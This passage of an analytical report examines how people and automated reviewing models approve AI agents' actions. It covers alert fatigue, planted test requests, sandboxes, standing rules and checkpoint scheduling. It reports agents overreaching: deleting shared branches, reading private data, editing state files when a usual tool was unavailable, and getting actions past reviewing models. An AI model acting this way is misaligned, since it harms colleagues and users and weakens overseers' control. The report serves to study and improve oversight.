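Some apparent inattention may be a reasonable use of time. Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to 25 million warnings in two browsers in the spring and early summer of 2013. The percentages are how often users ignored a warning and continued to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
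| Site may be an impostor (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot confirm the site's identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, and nearly all of those warnings were correct. They clicked through warnings about a site's identity far more often. Identity warnings often come from a badly configured server, and one earlier study found false ones on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. Akhawe and Felt accept that ignoring these warnings may be safe and rational, but say that doing so can train users to treat all of them as false.

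The figures also show signs of habituation. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about untrusted issuers, which made up 56% of identity warnings, and 57% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates. About half of those who clicked through an untrusted-issuer warning did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. So people appear to respond both to how often a warning is right and to how often they see it, and click logs cannot separate the two effects.

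Approval prompts resemble the identity warnings more than the others. A browser shows a malware warning only when it detects something suspicious, while an agent in manual mode asks for approval of almost every action.

Signal detection theory makes it possible to work out when ignoring rare harm is sensible. A reviewer who wants to keep total costs as low as possible should refuse a request when the evidence is more typical of harmful requests than of harmless ones by at least this factor:

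best threshold = (harmless share ÷ harmful share) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a miss).

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a false refusal is as bad as a miss, the evidence has to favour harm by 999 to 1 before the reviewer should refuse. If a false refusal wastes a minute and a miss loses two working days, roughly 1,000 minutes, the greater loss from a miss offsets the rarity of harmful requests, and the reviewer should refuse as soon as harm looks more likely than usual. The right threshold therefore depends on who bears the losses. A programmer who quickly approves the deletion of shared branches saves a few seconds while colleagues lose the branches, so clicking quickly can be sensible for the user but bad for the organisation.

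Experiments on the prevalence effect show that people shift their threshold for reporting a target when targets become rare, even when the task is to find every one. Wolfe and colleagues first reported this in 2005. In an artificial baggage-screening task, searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change mainly to the shifted threshold, with little loss of sensitivity. People also stop searching sooner, which for an approval request could mean reading only half the command.

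Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Without feedback, the opposite can happen, and people begin to include borderline cases in a category as it becomes rare. Someone who approves an agent's requests gets misleading feedback, because after nearly every approval the agent carries on and nothing bad seems to happen, even when there is damage that a colleague has yet to find. This ought to make the reviewer approve more requests.

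A second reviewer doesn't always solve the problem, because when harmful requests are rare, all reviewers become less inclined to flag them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed laboratory data from students looking for cancerous blood cells, which made up 10% of the images. Individually, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven missed slightly more, since voting amplifies whatever most people do. Three independent reviewers with the catch rate of Anthropic's testers would catch only about 5% of harmful requests by majority vote. If a single refusal were enough to block the command, they would catch 35%, but they would take three times as much working time as one reviewer.

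### Inability to judge the request

Alert, motivated people can also miss a harmful request if the prompt doesn't show what it would do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. The paper's example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains, and rereading the prompt would not reveal what that is.

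In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The catch rate also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which is hard to explain by fatigue. People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that people who missed defects would have caught them by looking longer.

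Testers may have missed some of the planted commands because they couldn't tell they were dangerous. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous, but what is clear to a security engineer may not be clear to a paid tester in an unfamiliar environment. The test needed a comparison group with similar skills and no other work to do, who would look at the same commands and identify the dangerous ones. If that group had caught 95% of them, the problem would have been attention. If it had caught only 30%, most of the testers' misses would have needed a remedy other than closer attention, such as a clearer prompt or a better-qualified reviewer.

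If breaks or shorter sittings had kept every tester at the early level, they would still have approved 83% of the dangerous commands, judging by the two figures for session length. The cause of those misses was already present near the start. It could have been old habits, low stakes, an expectation that harm is rare, or an inability to recognize the danger.

A team can separate these causes in its own test. It can place harmful requests at random points in a session to measure the effect of repetition and time, and vary their number to measure the effect of rarity. Planting the same kind of request twice, with different names, helps to separate lapses from inability. In *Errors in visual search*, people missed clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. A reviewer who misses half of the planted requests at random would catch both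 requests in a pair a quarter of the time, just one of them half the time, and neither a quarter of the time, while a reviewer who can't recognise a certain kind of command will miss both every time.

### Running a planted test safely

Airports have for years tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify screeners who perform badly. In the United States, screeners who fall below a monthly standard have to take further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*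 (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

The program that displays approval requests should insert the planted ones, so that the agent never holds the harmful command. Approving a planted request should run nothing, and the command should name files and servers that do not exist, in case a reviewer pastes it into a terminal. The reviewer has to learn that the request was planted straight after answering. Otherwise, someone who refuses it may spend the afternoon investigating an agent that has done nothing wrong. It is fairest to tell staff in advance that some requests are planted, without saying when.

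The test should include harmless requests that look odd as well as harmful ones, and count how often people refuse each kind. Without the harmless ones, a team could mistake a general increase in suspicion for better judgement.

Planted requests also need to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that projected images sometimes contain visual flaws or show implausible situations, and a screener who learns to recognise the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. An equally implausible planted request would be a command to erase an entire disk, issued by an agent that was correcting a spelling mistake. Planted requests are better when they are based on real incidents, such as the agent that deleted remote branches or the one that picked a similarly named job.

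Planting requests changes how people behave, so the results apply to a workflow that includes them. Epping and colleagues showed this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every version of the contest, 20% of the ordinary images showed a cancerous blood cell. A third of all images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. When 20% of these known images were cancerous, people missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the ordinary images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half of the known images were cancerous, people became more suspicious of every image, so misses fell and false alarms rose until the two rates were much closer.

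Becker and colleagues got a better result in a simpler task. They had 102 students search 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. One group also saw 50 planted displays with feedback, scattered among the others, and another saw 50 such displays in a block halfway through. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment, with two kinds of target, the improvement depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real one. Training reviewers on planted deletions may therefore do little to help them spot a leaked password.

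Any improvement may also be short-lived. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task was one in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after adjustment for difficulty. If planted requests do sharpen attention, a team would have to keep planting them. A team could instead have two people review each request, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases detected no more than having two people screen every case.

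### How many requests to plant

Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted requests. The catch rate is 80%, but the number is so small that the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval, Wilson's formula, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed catch rate, n the number of planted requests and z is 1.96. For 24 out of 30, it gives an interval from about 63% to just over 90%.

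| Planted requests | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% |

A reviewer who misses one harmful request in nine could still catch all 30 planted in a test. A test of that size can therefore show that a workflow is failing badly, as it would have for Anthropic's, but it is too small to rank individual reviewers.

Comparing two arrangements takes more planted harmful requests than testing one. If people catch 80% of harmful requests when they decide in batches and 65% when requests arrive one at a time, a team needs about 135 planted requests in each arrangement to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the one-at-a-time rate is 70% instead, the team needs about 290 in each.

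Giving this many planted requests to one reviewer would distort the test. Someone who reviews 60 requests a day answers about 1,260 in a month. If 1 in 1,000 is truly harmful, they see one or two harmful requests a month. Adding 30 planted ones raises the harmful share to about 2.4%, about 24 times the natural rate, and the reviewer should then catch more because of the prevalence effect. Spreading the planted requests over a whole department, at one or two per person per month, keeps harmful requests rare. It also measures the group's performance better, since 30 answers from one person mostly reflect how that person performs.

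### Hours per catch

With a catch rate, a team can calculate how much working time it takes to stop one harmful request:

time per catch = time per request ÷ (harmful share × catch rate).

A reviewer who answers 100 requests per working day answers 25,000 a year, which takes 56 hours at 8 seconds each. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees 25 harmful requests a year and, with a catch rate of 13.6%, refuses between three and four of them. This works out to about 16 hours of reviewing for each harmful request caught.

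| Time per request | Harmful share | Catch rate | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | 16 |
| 28 seconds, including 20 to resume other work | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | 57 |
| 30 seconds of careful reading | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 10 |
| 8 seconds | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | 163 |
| 8 seconds | 1 in 100 | 13.6% | 1.6 |

Careful reading can take less time per harmful request caught than quick reading. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each request instead of 8 takes 3.75 times as long, so the time per catch falls only if the catch rate rises from 13.6% to more than 51%. The 80% catch rate in the table is an assumption, and only a test with planted requests could show whether careful reading achieves it. Careful reading would also take 208 hours a year instead of 56, and few people would keep that up voluntarily.

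The formula leaves out false refusals. If the same person refuses 3% of requests, as Claude Code users do, they will refuse 750 a year, and three or four of those refusals will stop something harmful. Many of the others may usefully correct the agent's work, but they don't improve safety.

The share of requests that are harmful is the hardest number to obtain. One way to estimate it is to have an expert review a random sample of past requests with plenty of time and full information. If the expert checks 3,000 and finds none harmful, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of checking, but a rough figure is enough to decide whether reading the requests is worthwhile.

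Whether 16 hours per catch is a good use of time depends on the damage prevented. Restoring a few deleted branches might take an hour, while recovering from the loss of a production database could take weeks. Reviewers see both kinds of request in the same stream, and an average over all of them doesn't show that a few would justify even 163 hours per catch.

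## Deciding which requests need a person

Reviewers can spend hours on the few requests that could do serious damage only if most other requests never reach them. To reduce the number that do, a team can first confine the agent so that some harms cannot happen, then write standing rules for requests with an obvious answer, let automated review settle most of the rest, and send what remains to a person.

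In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the sandbox let all but 720 run without approval, and the reviewing model denied seven of the 720. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At a rate of three requests per 10,000 actions, the person in the earlier example, whose agents take about 830 actions a day, would get about one request every four days instead of 60 a day.

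### What makes an action risky

Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Nobody knows either before an action runs, so a designer has to sort requests by features that are easier to check. The most useful are whether someone can undo the action, whether it affects anything outside the user's environment, and whether the task called for it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about similar things, including whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

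| Action | Can someone undo it? | Does it reach beyond the user? | Did the task call for it? | Where to send it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Yes | No | Yes | Let it run in the sandbox |
| Run the project's tests | Usually | No | Yes | Narrow "allow" rule |
| Install a package the project doesn't list | Mostly | Possibly | Unclear | Automated review |
| Delete branches on a shared server | With effort | Yes | Unclear | A person |
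| Post private code on a public site | No | Yes | No | "Never" rule |

A team should probably treat access to confidential data as an outside effect, even when the agent only reads it. Reading a user's bank transactions or private messages discloses them to the agent, and nobody can undo that. However, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets read-only operations proceed without approval because they change nothing.

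An action that helps with a task is also easy to mistake for one the user authorised. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that a retrieved document may give an agent facts it needs without giving it permission to disclose anything further. Reading bank statements would help an assistant draw up a travel budget, but someone who asked for the budget may not have meant to give the assistant access to their accounts.

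Even with agreed criteria, people will disagree about which actions need approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model labeled the same 125 actions in three reviewer roles. It considered 45 of them safe as the "cautious" reviewer and 87 as the "pragmatic" one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but if a team never writes down its threshold for requiring approval, each reviewer will apply a different one.

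### Confining the agent

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on files and network connections, so those limits also apply to any script the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs both kinds of limit. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, which would reduce 60 requests a day to about ten.

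Confinement can also make a particular harm impossible. The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's repository credentials outside the sandbox, and a separate program checks that the agent pushes changes only to the branch set up for it. The command that deleted the remote branches in the opening case should fail there, even if nobody reviews it.

An agent can still damage whatever the sandbox lets it reach. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and one with write access to a project can modify the code. Actions inside the sandbox usually run without review, so a mistake in setting its limits goes unnoticed.

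Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a gap of this kind in Claude Code's automated review, which skips edits to files in the project folder. They gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running and deploying software. The review skipped 37% of the 253 actions that changed something because they were edits to project files. In clean-up tasks, agents that could not find the usual command-line tool instead edited the files that record the system's state, and 93% of the actions that should have been blocked went through. Letting an agent edit a folder freely is therefore safe only if the user can restore both the files in it and anything they control.

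When harmless actions keep hitting the boundary, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends expanding it slightly, for example by adding a scratch folder, instead of having a reviewer keep approving the same action. This is good advice as long as each addition is small.

### Standing rules

A standing rule works well when the right decision about an action depends little on the circumstances. Running a project's tests is nearly always fine. Deleting a folder and everything in it is dangerous often enough that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid it outright, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three of its customers.

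Most rules that people write for themselves are much broader. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with a rule this broad was either about 48% or about 24%.

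By the same count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Such rules may give up little protection if the user was not reading the prompts. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the earlier estimate implies that a user no more careful than Anthropic's testers saves about 16 hours of answering prompts for each additional harmful command that a broad rule lets through.

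Broad "allow" rules are much riskier when automated review is on, because a command that matches one may never reach the reviewing model, which would probably have stopped most harmful commands. Anthropic therefore suspends the broadest rules during automated review and keeps the narrow ones. It admits that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete.

A narrow rule names the exact command. OpenAI suggests allowing "cargo test", which runs the tests of a program written in Rust, and avoiding rules that allow every command beginning with "python" or "curl". AWS suggests tying each rule to a specific command, type of parameter or resource, and making it revocable. It also suggests excluding high-risk operations from standing rules or requiring someone to periodically reconfirm the rules that allow them.

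People who don't program need rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", and software then has to work out which tools can delete. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had a language model judge what 120 tools could do from their descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and stopped 4% of the tools it didn't cover. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interventions to 7%.

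Even an exact rule can't distinguish two situations that use the same command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing files that a program can regenerate. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one of their two projects it removed only the build folder, and in the other it removed the source code and its history.

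### Automated review

Claude Code lets read-only tools, actions covered by narrow rules and edits inside the project run without further checks. A reviewing model checks everything else in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons at length about the actions it flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far.

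| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage misses more harmful actions but wrongly blocks far fewer harmless ones. It also improves the model's ability to distinguish the two, raising sensitivity from about 2.9 to 3.6 by the formula given earlier. The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 excessive actions, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

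At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the model stops about eight of them and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless ones. For a person who reviewed only the blocked actions, roughly one in six would be harmful, instead of one in 1,000. That should counteract the prevalence effect, but the person would never see the roughly two harmful actions that the model allowed.

A wrong block usually doesn't stop the work, because the agent gets the reason and tries another way. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. A team at Gusto, a business software company, found that about 10% of its sessions included a denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the model is useful, but the denials could just as well have been wrong, since nobody reports how many were right.

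Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewing model stopped the agent in 90.3% of invented cases where it went too far, and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure measures agreement with users, some of whom may not have read what they approved.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it could take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed change to the code, as permission to overwrite the record of earlier changes. This helps to explain why Ji and colleagues found much worse results with ambiguous requests. The model missed 70% of the harmful actions it checked and wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The system as a whole missed 81% of harmful actions, including file edits that the model never checked. Ji and colleagues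 deliberately chose unclear requests, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since the test in April. Even so, a user who gives vague instructions should expect less protection than the 17% miss rate implies.

The reviewing model may also misjudge what a command will do. Wu and colleagues addressed this by running each command in a disposable copy of the project and giving the model a short report of what changed. If the model rejected the command, the system discarded the changes. They tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 matching tasks with the same command but a harmless tool.

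| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | – |
| Claude Code's automated review | 63% | 4% |
| Model with the conversation only | 18% | 62% |
| Model with a prediction of the effects | 4% | 62% |
| Model with the observed effects | 8% | 1% |

A model that saw only the conversation could reduce harm by being suspicious of everything. Seeing a command's effects reduced its wrong blocks, but better guesses about those effects did not. The experiment used a substitute model inside Claude Code's review system, so the second row may understate the real product's performance. Running the command first in a disposable copy added about half a second when the model allowed it. Discarding the copy can't undo an email or a payment, so the copy had no network access.

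Adding a second reviewing model is less promising. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, had models judge 1,215 access requests with known correct answers. The best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree prevented the one wrong approval but led to another 171 legitimate requests being refused. In a different part of the study, a smaller model that had to explain its decisions in a set format gave no usable answer for about three quarters of the requests. The system blocked them all, so the model looked strict when it had only failed to use the required format. Comparisons of automated reviewers should therefore count failed reviews separately from refusals.

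Designers also disagree about what the reviewing model should see. Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's actions, but leaves out the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which could contain hostile instructions. As a result, the model can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's identification number or made it up. OpenAI includes the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions. AWS would use fixed rules to decide how risky a request is, rather than a model that has seen untrusted content. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested their reviewing models with deliberate attacks, both found harmful actions that the models allowed, so fixed rules are still better for preventing anything that must never happen.

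### Yan's comparison of three designs

Yan tested whether such measures improve people's own decisions. The experiment took place online on 4 and 5 August 2026 with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, errands and travel, in which the assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond them:

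- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

One group allowed or denied every action. For the second group, a model had allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group each set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fitted none of the categories and ran automatically.

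| | Every action | Automated review first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts by 40% but didn't reliably save time. The adjusted estimate was 13 seconds saved compared with approving every action, with a 95% interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Setting the rules took about 31 seconds of the total, so they might save more time over several days.

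The rules also gave weaker protection. After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from automated review was 14.5 points, but this was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules left the decision until a request came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the participant approved them when asked. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" instead. That choice was understandable because they could not know which requests were coming, but participants usually approved requests when asked.

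The 67% approval rate may be inflated, because people in this group saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask", and those who distrusted a category most may have set it to "never". This can't explain the whole difference, because even if they would have refused all 46 overreach actions that their rules settled automatically, they would have approved 54% of the total, still more than either of the other groups. Yan does not identify the reason, but people who had already written rules may have felt that the assistant was under control.

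Participants in the automated review group also saw fewer prompts but did not scrutinize them more closely. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for participants who decided every action, but this may be because the model had removed the easiest prompts. They still blocked slightly less overreach. The prevalence effect would predict that they blocked more, because seven of their ten prompts went beyond the task, compared with seven of 18 for those who decided every action.

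Approving an extra action is not necessarily a mistake, because a person can decide on the spot that they want travel insurance, for example. More than four in five people in every group let the assistant call the airport. People who decided every action approved 32% of the overreach, excluding that call. But some approvals conflicted with how participants had judged example actions beforehand. People who set rules were prompted 56 times about actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of those prompts.

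Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone to bring it closer to the others in size. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people in that group, the rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approving every action, so the later recruits did not create the result. The designs also differed in several ways at once, and the four categories were coarse. Somebody might have allowed messages to a roommate if the same choice had not also covered public posts. The study covered a single simulated day, too short to show whether people would improve their rules with practice, and no real money or messages were at stake.

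People who decided every action blocked 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in the planted-command test, where bad requests were much rarer. They also refused about 6% of the required actions, which implies a sensitivity of 1.8. A reviewer with the same sensitivity who was more reluctant to refuse, and rejected only 0.2% of harmless requests, would catch 13.6% of the harmful ones. The rarity of bad requests could therefore explain the whole gap by making reviewers more reluctant to refuse. Checking this would require the false refusal rate, which Anthropic's test lacks.

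The two studies also differed in their participants and the kind of harm. Yan's lay participants could easily understand "Read your private messages", whereas Anthropic's professional testers had to recognise a dangerous shell command in the middle of a coding job. The 60% is a better guide for designers of consumer assistants and the 13.6% for designers of coding agents, but neither study shows what people do with their own accounts and files.

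### When more requests let more harm through

Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, too few to show what happens to someone who gets hundreds. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan explores this with a simulation. The chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action when it is the nth request is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to request C. After that, the chance falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, 40 requests later, and stays there.

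The simulation applies this to the same 125 actions, 83 of which Turan considered dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A model scores the risk of each action. Actions that score above a cut-off go to the reviewer, and the rest run automatically.

| Capacity C | Share of actions sent at the best cut-off | Dangerous actions let through at that cut-off | Let through if the reviewer gets everything |
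|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A rough calculation for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 shows why sending every request catches fewer dangerous actions than sending only some. A reviewer who gets all 125 requests catches every dangerous action in the first 25, gets worse over the next 40, and has only a 20% chance of catching each one in the last 60. The average chance is 48%. A reviewer who gets 80 requests has only 15 at the 20% level and averages just under 65%. Suppose 83 of the 125 actions are dangerous, including eight of the 45 held back from the second reviewer, and the dangerous requests are spread evenly through each queue. The first reviewer catches about 40 dangerous actions and the second about 48, even though the second never sees eight of them.

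The extra requests do harm by pushing dangerous ones further back in the queue. If the system showed the most suspicious requests first, the reviewer could answer the same 80 in the same condition and then have a 20% chance of catching each of the other eight. In this model, sending everything would do no harm. A system can sort a batch this way, but requests in a stream arrive in the order the agent makes them.

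The decline is an assumption. Turan took the idea that reviewers tire from earlier research, but chose the slope and the minimum without fitting the curve to people's decisions. The formula also starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and it has no term for rest. The figure of about two thirds depends heavily on the test set, in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous. Where one request in 1,000 is harmful, a good filter would send far fewer requests to a person. The model does show that if scrutiny falls as the number of requests rises, a designer can't assume that adding a harmless prompt has no downside.

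### What to leave for the person

Asking the user makes more sense when a system is unsure what the user meant than when it is unsure what a command will do. The user knows what they meant, and a programmer can answer "Did you mean the branches on the shared server too?" in a few seconds. Asking what a command will do is often less useful, because the user may know no more about the contents of a script than the reviewing model does, and the system can find out by running the command in a disposable copy.

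The customers Vorwerck interviewed still check actions themselves when those actions affect other people or are hard to undo. An engineer at Nuro checks code reviews before they go out under his name, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health blocks automatic approval of emails and chat messages. At Gusto, an engineer goes back to checking each action when working on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, but their exceptions match the criteria above.

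When an action affects other people, the user may also be the wrong person to ask. The programmer can say which branches they meant by "old branches", but not whether a colleague still needs one of them. In the case of the cancelled job, the user could confirm which job they meant, but if it belonged to someone else, only that person could permit its deletion. AWS allows for one or more separate reviewers for the riskiest operations. This protects the colleague, but the agent then has to wait for someone who didn't give it the task.

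## Choosing when to ask: at once, at checkpoints or at set times

An agent that asks for approval at once interrupts someone. One that asks later sits idle for longer, or builds more work on a mistake and then has to redo it. Asking late does more harm when the agent's steps build on one another, because a late check can mean redoing most of a task, whereas a late answer to an unrelated request delays only that action.

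### Steps that build on one another

If an agent planning a trip picks the wrong arrival date and then books a hotel, a taxi and restaurants around it, a user who checks only at the end will have to send nearly all of it back. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put checkpoints in such tasks. A checkpoint is a pause at which the user reviews what the agent has done since the last one, and either lets it continue or sends the work back. Because the review comes after the actions, checkpoints suit work that the agent can redo. Users who want to decide on a deletion or a payment before it happens still need an approval request.

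The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks each, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When something had gone wrong, most people checked whether the latest screen matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They told the agent how to correct that step, then waited while it redid the step and everything after it.

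The model adds up the expected time for these four activities. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. If each activity takes the same time at every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [d × (m − i) + x + r × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

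- c is the time to confirm the work at the checkpoint
- P is the chance that all the steps since the last checkpoint are right, found by multiplying their success probabilities
- F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one
- d is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
- x is the time to tell the agent how to correct the mistake
- r is the time the agent takes to redo one step
- V(i) is the shortest expected time from step i to the end, which is the smallest T(i, j) for any choice of j, and is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.

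If there are no mistakes at the checkpoint, the user has spent only time c and carries on from step j. If step m was wrong, the user has also inspected every step up to m, corrected it and waited for the rest. Only the steps before m then count as confirmed. The formula leaves out the agent's first run, which takes equally long under any schedule. The correction time x doesn't affect the choice either, since every mistake needs correcting eventually. A program can find the best schedule by working backwards from the last step.

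Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. If the first checkpoint comes after step 2, the user will find one of three things.

| What the user finds | Chance | Time beyond confirming | Steps now confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 0.49 | None | 1 and 2 |
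| Step 1 wrong | 0.30 | 1 to inspect, 2 to redo | None |
| Only step 2 wrong | 0.21 | 2 to inspect, 1 to redo | 1 |

Working backwards gives V(1) = 5.5 and V(2) = 3.2, so

V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.2 + 0.30 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.5).

V(0) appears on both sides because a mistake in step 1 puts the user back at the start. Solving for V(0) gives 7.5 units. The best schedule has one checkpoint after the two unreliable steps and another at the end. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. The schedule also changes as errors turn up, so a user who finds that only step 2 was wrong should next check after step 3.

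The result depends heavily on how long each confirmation takes. The example assumes the user is on hand. If confirming took five units because the user had to leave other work each time, a single check at the end would be best, at 19.0 units compared with 19.8 for the same two checkpoints. Someone already watching the agent should therefore get more checkpoints than someone writing a design document.

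The best time to ask also depends on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. When each step succeeded 99% of the time, the best schedule had only one checkpoint, at the end, although about 15% of such tasks would still contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues based their settings on agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks correctly. Agents have improved a lot since, so a team that copied the paper's schedules would probably check too often.

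The model also assumes that users notice every mistake at a checkpoint. In five of the 40 trials with commercial agents, people missed a mistake. Missing one at a checkpoint does extra damage, because the user then treats the earlier steps as confirmed and looks in the wrong place for the cause of any later problem.

### The checkpoint experiment

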